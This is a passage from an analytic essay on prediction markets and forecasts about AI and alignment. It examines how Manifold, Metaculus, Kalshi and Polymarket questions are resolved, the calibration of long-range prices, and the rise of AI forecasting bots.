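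Averaging the prices caused a more serious problem, which the Manifold user Bolton Bailey pointed out. Suppose that project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and that each paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but any paper it produces is certain to be accepted and to get ten citations. The average of the three prices is 60% for A and 73% for B, so B wins, even though A's expected number of successes is 1.6 out of three and B's is only 0.6.

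Geodesic confirmed that B would win. It kept the simple average so that traders could see at a glance which project was ahead, and argued that such cases were unlikely because a small team can fairly easily produce a paper in nine months. The rule would do more harm with projects that often fail to produce anything. Multiplying the later prices by the chance of a paper would fix the problem but would require some mental arithmetic.

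Geodesic declined to choose any projects at random. It argued that the projects were similar kinds of action, that the market made the decision, and that the mentors could trade on what they knew, as Hanson recommends. These conditions reduce the danger that hidden information drives both the choice and the result. But the mentors also had a stake in the choice, and they could affect the outcomes by how hard they worked on a project or whether they submitted a paper.

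A LessWrong reader worried that using upvotes as a measure would encourage people to game the forum's voting system. Geodesic replied that nobody on the projects gained anything extra from upvotes, and that it would resolve a market N/A if someone had seriously and obviously manipulated the measure beyond repair. It thought this very unlikely. The worry would be much stronger if trials like this became common and money or jobs depended on the results. Upvotes and citations are only rough measures of a project's contribution to safety, and Geodesic didn't claim they were the best ones.

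### Explaining an outcome that hasn't happened

Yudkowsky's Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* is about why AGI might turn out okay. That is exactly what people want to know, but the market may be impossible to settle. In February 2026 it had 593 traders, who had traded about 370,000 mana. The leading answer, at 19%, was that something simple "just works", such as training a model on human text and then using human feedback to make it unfailingly nice. Another answer, at 18%, was that progress would be gradual enough for earlier discoveries to deal with each new danger. A catch-all answer, at 16%, was that something wonderful would happen which none of the other answers described well.

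An outcome counts as okay only if it achieves "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value" and people alive now don't die or suffer some other awful fate. That value is measured against what a superintelligence could achieve if it correctly worked out and acted on what humanity would want on reflection. Manifold lists one exception: if civilisation collapses before AGI and a wiser one replaces it, the outcome can count as okay even if many people alive today die.

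Whoever resolves the market must therefore estimate the value of the best possible future, decide whether the actual one is worth at least a fifth as much, and identify the main cause. Historians still argue over the causes of even well-documented wars. Perhaps a benevolent superintelligence could settle these questions easily, but traders today can't know how it would interpret the answers.

Someone who is certain that the leading answer is right and buys it at 19% would earn just under 1% a year if the market paid out at its close in 2200. In August 2025, one trader offered to help another exit a position and advised putting the money into "things that resolve sooner". The second trader declined because they thought the market might resolve soon, and added that the survival of family and friends mattered more than winning any of these bets.

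The little trading that occurs can shift the answers considerably. A November 2025 copy of the Manifold page shows the top answer at 17%. The second answer, that solving alignment on the first critical attempt would be easier than Yudkowsky predicts, was at 13%. By February 2026 the second answer had fallen to 9%, though only eleven more people had traded and the total volume still rounded to 370,000 mana.

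The list of answers can also affect prices. Yudkowsky warned on Manifold that people tend to assign more total probability to a possibility when it is divided into many subcategories. Traders could profit by selling the overpriced answers if the market were about to pay out, but few have a reason to when the payout is distant, so the prices probably have the same bias as a survey. The meaning of the catch-all answer may also change when someone adds a new answer. A trader who buys it because she expects a surprise can lose part of what she bought if another user later adds an answer describing that surprise.

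An offshoot let users submit their own answers, and 349 people traded in it. Manifold shows "We create a truth economy" leading at 15%, with a link to a market by a user called Krantz, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" second at 14%. These prices are useful mainly to someone who wants to advertise an idea. A trader who finds them absurd can bet against them, but would probably have to wait for AGI to collect any winnings.

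Another version lets traders bet against individual answers, and Manifold says it will manage and resolve this one itself. This removes the risk that a single creator loses interest, though Manifold would still have to exist when the market is due to be resolved.

On Manifold, a user called Tetraspace opened *If a huge alignment effort is part of the reason for AI*, a conditional market on whether such an effort would involve a new AI paradigm. It resolves N/A if superintelligence doesn't have an okay outcome, or if a huge alignment effort isn't part of the reason for that outcome. Tetraspace defines a huge effort as being willing to give up a two-year lead in AI capabilities for the sake of alignment, and a new paradigm as anything other than deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. If Anthropic used the usual human feedback to train its Claude Opus model to support humanity's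 considered wishes, that wouldn't count as a huge effort, however well it worked.

The careful definitions clarify the bet without making it more likely to pay out. The chances below are invented for illustration, and each assumes the earlier conditions have been met. The last column gives the expected gain from honestly moving the price from 0.40 to 0.60 with b = 100, before subtracting any cost of waiting.

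| Condition | Chance | q so far | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 8.1 |
| Superintelligence arrives by 2100 | 80% | 0.80 | 6.5 |
| The outcome is okay | 50% | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| A huge alignment effort is part of the reason | 20% | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Somebody resolves the market correctly | 50% | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The market closes in 2100. Even if it were certain to pay then, a trader who put the probability at 60% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere would have no reason to correct any price between 3% and 98%. In March 2026 the price was 58%, but only four people had traded, for a total of 265 mana, so the price may reflect just one trader's opinion.

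### Tests of AGI and who applies them

Questions about the arrival of AGI are more modest than questions about why it went well, but their writers still have to define AGI. The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass four tests. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize contest. It must score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. And it must learn to explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

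These tests looked objective when Metaculus wrote the question in 2020, but several are hard to apply to current systems. The Loebner Prize has been defunct since that year, so someone must decide what counts as a test "of the type". Developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include far more than ten old exams, and outsiders usually can't check. AI companies also have little commercial reason to work on a 1984 video game.

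A forecaster therefore has to predict both when AI will be able to pass and when somebody will demonstrate it in the required way. A late forecast might mean that she expects slow progress, or only that she expects nobody to bother with the game. If Metaculus interpreted the tests loosely to avoid this, forecasters who had followed the exact wording could reasonably feel cheated. The problem would be worse on a market, where they would lose their stakes.

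Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket need terms that somebody can apply within hours or days. One solution is to ask whether a named company will announce by a certain date that it has built AGI. Checking for an announcement is easier than judging whether a system is AGI. But a company might announce early to attract investors, or stay silent because reaching AGI would change one of its contracts. Its employees would also know about the announcement before anyone else.

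An announcement can be ambiguous too. Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that the company has "more or less" built AGI. On Polymarket, a dispute could go to UMA's voters, who are paid to agree with the majority. Kalshi would decide the outcome itself, based on the contract's terms. Two contracts with nearly the same title could pay different sides, as happened with the contracts on Khamenei, even if everyone agreed on what the executive had said.

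If a question requires evidence as well as an announcement, someone must again make a difficult judgement. For Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges whom both sides have agreed on will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. For each paper, they must decide whether a person gave an AI agent only a single broad goal, such as finding out whether a certain kind of training makes language models misaligned, and the agent did the rest, from reading the literature to running the experiments.

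The market's creator also trades in it and has a separate $1,000 bet on "no" with Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara. This conflict of interest is tolerable because the creator must follow the panel's votes. The judges also have a narrower task than deciding whether AGI exists. They might struggle to find out how much a person helped the agent, but they can ask the researchers. The drawback is that the question covers only the best-regarded papers from one month, which may not represent AI research in general.

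### Two markets that settled early

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team formed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Manifold soon had at least two markets on whether the team would succeed, and both had resolved to "no" by late May 2024, after OpenAI disbanded it.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had 163 traders and a deadline of 1 January 2027. The creator set a vague standard, a breakthrough about as significant for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. But the examples of qualifying results were specific, and included finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition and editing it to introduce particular errors. Several traders objected that this would be impressive but far less important than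 the Transformer. The creator admitted that the standard was subjective and promised not to bet.

Nobody had to settle that argument, because the market's rules required it to resolve to "no" if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised before announcing a breakthrough. It resolved on 17 May, more than two and a half years early.

Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, a market with 108 traders, had a similar clause. Its creator, jcb, chose to use Yudkowsky's definition of the core technical problems. A user then argued that the market should resolve to "no" at once, because OpenAI was already working on something Yudkowsky wouldn't recognise as the problem. jcb refused, explaining that the clause was meant for a team that stopped working directly on alignment. After OpenAI disbanded the team, jcb would have preferred a direct statement from Yudkowsky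 but relied on a post Yudkowsky had retweeted, and invited him to object if this was wrong.

jcb had also said, when asked, that the market would resolve N/A if Yudkowsky were dead. The answer is a little grim, but a market that relies on one person's opinion needs it. tailcalled's description names advisers but doesn't say who would decide if tailcalled were unavailable, so the question would fall to Manifold's moderators. They could probably rule on an obvious failure. They would have much more trouble guessing what tailcalled would have considered important.

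Resolving to "no" when a team dissolves gets traders their money sooner, but it changes what the price means. Suppose the team has a 40% chance of surviving until the deadline, a 10% chance of a breakthrough if it survives, and no chance of one if it dissolves first. The correct price is then 4%, which a reader might take as a low estimate of the research's promise when it mostly reflects the chance that the team dissolves. If the market instead resolved N/A when the team dissolved, the correct price would be 10%, which is closer to an estimate of the research's promise. But traders would then win or lose money only 40% of the time, so they would have less incentive to bet accurately.

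Which version is better depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to join the team might want the 4%, because she would lose her job if it dissolved. A funder who could copy the team's research plan elsewhere would want the 10%. Someone writing a market should decide which reader it is for before choosing the clause.

A fixed date with "no" as the default also makes a market easier to settle when nothing dramatic happens. Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should* resolved to "no" in January with 22 traders. The creator only had to report whether they believed that aligning AI systems that do AI research should get more of the field's attention than any other problem. Yudkowsky's okay-outcome market has no default. Until AGI arrives, the passage of time alone can't rule out any of the answers, and even afterwards a judge must choose a cause.

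A well-worded question can still attract few traders. Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* is about a programme at the Alignment Research Center to formalise arguments that are convincing but fall short of proof. Researchers might use these arguments to tell whether a model predicts a smiling face on camera because someone will smile or because someone will tamper with the camera. The market has a clear subject and a date, 1 January 2027, but a copy of its page shows five traders and 51 mana.

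Yudkowsky's market, which may never pay anybody, drew 593 traders. His fame and the broad subject probably explain much of the difference in turnout, and the Superalignment markets show that a question that can be settled in practice can also attract many traders when it concerns a well-known company. But people who join a market that closes in 2200 mostly do so for reasons other than the payout, so the number of traders is a poor guide to how hard anyone has worked to get the price right.

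## How accurate long-range AI forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check the prices in Yudkowsky's market against an outcome, but many shorter-dated questions have resolved. Researchers often grade the prices and forecasts on those questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

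A forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, depends partly on the questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 10% forecasts, for example, come true 10% of the time, averages 0.09 on events with a 10% chance and 0.25 on coin flips. A poor score at long range may therefore mean only that distant events are hard to predict. Someone who knows little about those events can still be well calibrated if her probabilities are suitably cautious.

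### Prices months before the answer

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that Intrade prices were too close to 50%. Contracts priced at 0.20 paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 0.80 paid out 87.4% of the time. For political contracts, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias grew with the time left before resolution, but no market in the sample ran for more than 649 days, so the evidence on "long-term" markets covers less than two years.

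Today's exchanges have a similar bias. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and fitted the formula

> ln(P/(1−P)) = a + b·ln(m/(1−m))

where m is the price and P is how often contracts at that price paid out. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are calibrated. If a is 0 and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average b was 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before the close. With a at 0, a slope of 1.32 means that contracts priced at 0.80 pay out about 86% of the time.

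The average is a poor guide to any particular subject. For contracts with a month or more left, the slope b was 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment, so a price of 0.80 would imply a probability of roughly 92% in politics and 79% in entertainment. Le's six categories don't include AI, and about half of the raw variation between slopes is estimation noise. The longest time category is "one month or more", which groups contracts that have five weeks left with those that have two years left.

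In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) divide Polymarket's longer horizons more finely and take one price per market per day.

| Time until settlement | Prices | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 194,406 | 0.032 |
| 30 to 60 days | 109,123 | 0.063 |
| 60 to 120 days | 111,181 | 0.085 |
| 120 to 180 days | 50,769 | 0.086 |
| More than 180 days | 41,933 | 0.107 |

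These scores overstate the markets' accuracy because of how Gebele and Matthes chose their sample. They kept only markets in which one side stayed at 0.90 or above for seven days in a row, and they dropped markets where the price later reversed sharply, which excludes some of the worst errors. Even in this favourable sample, the score was more than three times as bad beyond 180 days as in the last month.

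Gebele and Matthes also estimated how much of the long-range bias comes from locked-up money. For months, a "no" share in Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" cost about $0.96. A buyer would earn about 4.2% by holding it for most of the year, so the four-cent gap below the $1 payout need not mean that anyone took the possibility seriously. Gebele and Matthes used the highest prices at each horizon to estimate the discount for waiting, then removed that discount from the other prices. Among contracts priced at 0.90 or more, this reduced the growth of the bias with time by 48% to 88%, depending on how they measured the discount. The share caused by locked-up money could be lower, because some of what they count as a discount may be real doubt about the outcome.

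However, removing the discount improved the Brier score beyond 180 days by only 0.6%. Compensating traders for the wait can correct a systematic bias, but it doesn't give them any new information about the outcome.

A biased price may still be more accurate than the alternatives. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with national polls before the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and found that the markets outperformed the polls at longer horizons. But five elections is a small sample, and polls are easy to beat months in advance because they measure how people would vote on the day they are asked.

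### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus, whose users don't lock up money, combines their forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction also gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%. An older tally lists Brier scores at different times before resolution.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Community | Metaculus | AI questions | Community | Metaculus |
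|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 | – | – | – |

The Community Prediction did slightly worse on AI questions a year ahead than always forecasting 50%. The Metaculus Prediction, which uses the same people's forecasts, appears to get more accurate on AI questions at longer horizons. Thirteen questions are too few to support either trend, and each row covers a different set of questions.

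In 2023, Metaculus checked its forecasts on 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI. Averaged over the life of each question, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182, where lower is better. Critics had called the site's AI forecasts close to chance, citing a score of 0.237 that turned out to cover only some of the questions. Metaculus replied with a simulation showing that a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score is no evidence of poor calibration.

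*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* reports a score of 0.2027 on an earlier set of questions, almost the same as the 0.2032 that perfectly calibrated forecasters would have expected. This doesn't prove that the forecasts were well calibrated, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

Metaculus also checked 88 AI questions that ask for a number or a date, and scored them by averaging the Brier score over every possible cut-off. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range. This is a clear improvement, but the even spread is easy to beat because it gives implausible values the same probability as plausible ones.

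Both sets include questions on AI research, export bans, company funding and the popularity of academic topics. Metaculus warns that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. A forecaster who predicts AI legislation well could still be very poor at predicting AGI.

### The olympiad gold medal

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made between June and October 2022. The questions covered threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and nearer-term developments that might be relevant to those threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

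Four of those answers concerned AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a broad academic exam) and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

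| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying each column gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, but the evidence for preferring the experts on AI is a good deal weaker than that, because the four results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which pushed up all four.

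Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both overestimated green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, so they were less wrong about AI but more wrong about carbon capture.

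Forecasts over a single year have done better. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most of the survey's respondents expected human-level AI fairly soon, so it is hard to tell whether the shorter horizon or their different outlook made their forecasts more accurate.

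In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert on a newer panel is probably underestimating AI progress as well. This fits the tournament results, but it is an interim judgement, because a forecast of slow progress can look wrong for years and still come true if progress later stalls.

### Why early results favour the optimists

Suppose someone writes 100 questions at the start of 2026, each about whether AI will reach a different milestone by the end of 2035. AI will reach 40 of the milestones, four each year. By the end of 2028, 12 questions have resolved, all to yes. A question like this can resolve to yes on any day, but to no only when the deadline passes, unless it has a special clause like the ones in the Superalignment markets.

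Three forecasters each gave the same probability for all 100 questions. Their Brier scores depend on when somebody adds them up.

| Forecast | After three years, 12 questions | After ten years, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.49 |

After three years, the forecaster who said 90% looks almost perfect, and the one who said 40% looks worse than someone who guessed 50%. By the end, their ranking has reversed, and the 40% forecast proves exactly right.

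The olympiad result has a mild version of this problem. The tournament asked in which year AI would win a gold medal, so the question could resolve in 2025 only because AI won early. A forecast of 2.3% was still a bad miss. But if forecasters expected other milestones too soon, those questions may still be open and the errors not yet counted. The three benchmark questions avoid this problem because they were about scores rather than dates.

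Some long-range forecasts are also missing from the record because their questions haven't come due. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* analyses a contest whose questions had horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Any comparison of short and long horizons at that date had to leave out the questions that were still open.

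The fairest remedy is to count a question only once its deadline has passed, whichever way it resolved. Forecasters can also give probabilities for several deadlines. A scorer could then grade everyone's "by the end of 2028" forecasts when that date arrives. If 12 questions had resolved yes and 88 had resolved no, someone who had said 12% for each would score 0.106, and being too optimistic would not improve anyone's score.

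### Twenty forecasts of 10%

Even unbiased results provide little evidence when there are few of them. Suppose a group has made 20 independent forecasts of 10%, and a researcher will call the group miscalibrated if five or more of the events happen. If the true rate is 10%, two will happen on average, and she has about a 4% chance of wrongly calling the group miscalibrated, which is a reasonable risk.

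If the true rate is 20%, the group's 10% forecasts are half what they should be. But there is a 63% chance that fewer than five events will happen, in which case the researcher won't detect the error. She needs about 78 forecasts to have an 80% chance of catching it while keeping the risk of a false alarm about the same.

Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, which makes their accuracy harder to measure. A single breakthrough can make twenty milestones happen early. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, 20 questions estimate the average rate only about as precisely as four independent questions would. Adding more questions of the same kind helps very little, and even a thousand would give a less precise estimate than five independent ones.

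Forecasts of unlikely events are also hard to judge, because the events usually don't happen, which teaches us little. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence. Questions about AI catastrophe have the same problem, and strong evidence would come only if a catastrophe happened.

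### A date that keeps moving

Metaculus's forecast date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. A forecast date can move without anyone having made a mistake, so the change doesn't by itself show that the earlier forecast was too optimistic, even though the tournament participants had been too pessimistic about AI.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. Her median date, with half the probability on either side, is five years away. If a year passes and the system hasn't arrived, she spreads her probability evenly over the remaining nine years. Her new median is four and a half years away, which is half a year later than the old one, although she has learned only that the system didn't arrive in the first year.

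She could have expected this. There was a 90% chance that her date would move half a year later and a 10% chance that the system would arrive in the first year, on average four and a half years before her original date. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, so she had no reason to start with a later date. A forecast date that drifts later most of the time is normal for an event that could happen suddenly.

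The drift can be larger. If she thinks the chance of arrival in the coming year is always 20%, however long people have already waited, her forecast date will move back a full year for every year without success. A forecast that always stays the same number of years away could therefore be right.

A bigger change in the date would suggest that forecasters had changed their minds about the technology or about when someone would run the tests. Changing a forecast after learning something new isn't an error. The accuracy of the August 2025 and July 2026 forecasts can't be compared until the system arrives, and then only on one result.

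### From months to decades

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes two possible ways around the long wait. A forecaster can predict shorter-term events that should correlate with the distant one and extrapolate from those. A reader can instead find people who are well calibrated over short periods and assume they will also do well over long ones.

The 2022 tournament makes short-term accuracy look less useful for deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Excluding the less accurate half of the participants would therefore leave much the same disagreement about the long-term risks. The result doesn't show that short-term skill fails to carry over to long-term questions, because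 nobody knows yet which of the long-term estimates are right.

Individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't clearly beat the trend formula. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent short-term record by expecting the world to carry on as before. That is a reason to doubt that such a record shows skill at forecasting AGI, because questions about AGI are largely about whether that expectation will hold.

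Long-range forecasters also get less practice. Someone who forecasts events a few months ahead can make hundreds of forecasts and learn from the mistakes, while someone who forecasts twenty years ahead might see two rounds of results in a career. This shortage of results makes it hard to correct the forecasts afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites work by Phan and colleagues in which a formula like Le's lowered the Brier score of AI forecasts from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Estimating a and b in the formula requires resolved questions, and no questions about AI alignment in 2050 have resolved.

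The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. The results should show whether the forecasters who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. That would be useful evidence about forecasts for 2035, but much less useful for forecasts for 2100.

### Will AI forecasters fix neglected markets?

AI systems can now forecast nearly as well as skilled people, at least over short periods. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which were selected using a separate set of questions. On 99 questions in early 2026, the professionals led by an average of 1.25 points. If the teams were equally good, luck would give the professionals a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time.

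The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points, as they would if they gave the outcome 70% and the bots gave it 57%. With a gap of 1.25 points, the bots would give it 69%. All the questions resolved within months, so the bots' improvement isn't direct evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2040 are.

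Forecasting bots will answer long-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave 7%. A second company's bot gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%, depending on the wording. This agreement is encouraging but could come from shared assumptions. In a Metaculus survey, the ten highest-placed bot makers who replied all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts.

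Cheap forecasts remove one obstacle to accurate prices. In the earlier example, research that cost a trader 5 was worthwhile only if q, the chance that the market pays out, was above 0.62. If a bot can do the same research for 0.5, it is worthwhile for any q above about 0.06, ignoring the cost of waiting.

Using an $8 forecasting bot doesn't change the cost of waiting for a market to resolve, so the range of prices at which a trader has no reason to bet is the same whether her estimate came from the bot or from a month of reading.

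A good bot may have even less reason than a person to bet on a distant question, because it can earn more elsewhere. One company told Alexander that its bot was beating the stock market by 25%. If a bot could earn 25% a year elsewhere and its forecast was 60%, it would have no reason to trade in a five-year market at any price between 0.20 and 0.87, even if the market was certain to pay out. Page and Clemen suspected that something similar kept skilled traders away from distant contracts on Intrade, although the site paid interest on large balances. A trader who makes 2% on each bet gives up about 10% if a slow market ties up her money while she could have made five other bets.

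These returns may not last. Another founder said his bot had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but couldn't repeat this because it had already taken the easy money and now faced competition from similar bots. As short-term profits shrink, bots should become more willing to trade in markets that take longer to resolve. But they could still buy bonds instead, and competition between bots can't remove the no-trade range which that option creates.

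Bots should help most with conditional markets that pay or refund within weeks, such as markets on which of several projects to fund. They can earn less in the small alignment markets on Manifold. At the 2024 exchange rate, the $8 that Alexander spent on one forecast would be worth more than 5,000 mana, and people had traded only 8,000 mana in total in tailcalled's market on Natural Abstractions. A bot would have to cost much less than $8 per forecast to make a profit there, and it would still be predicting tailcalled's opinion.

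Readers could also ask the bot directly instead of using a market. They could do this without anyone tying up money, and Alexander points out that a user can ask about the effect of a decision without writing a conditional market. But nobody can grade the answer, and the bots' reputation comes from questions that people could grade.

Alexander asked two bots for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. He still supports the effort to get such a treaty, reasoning that the question was probably outside what the bots are good at and that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on AI. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the bots' forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views. He may be right about the bots' limits, but a short-term track record can't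 show whether he is.
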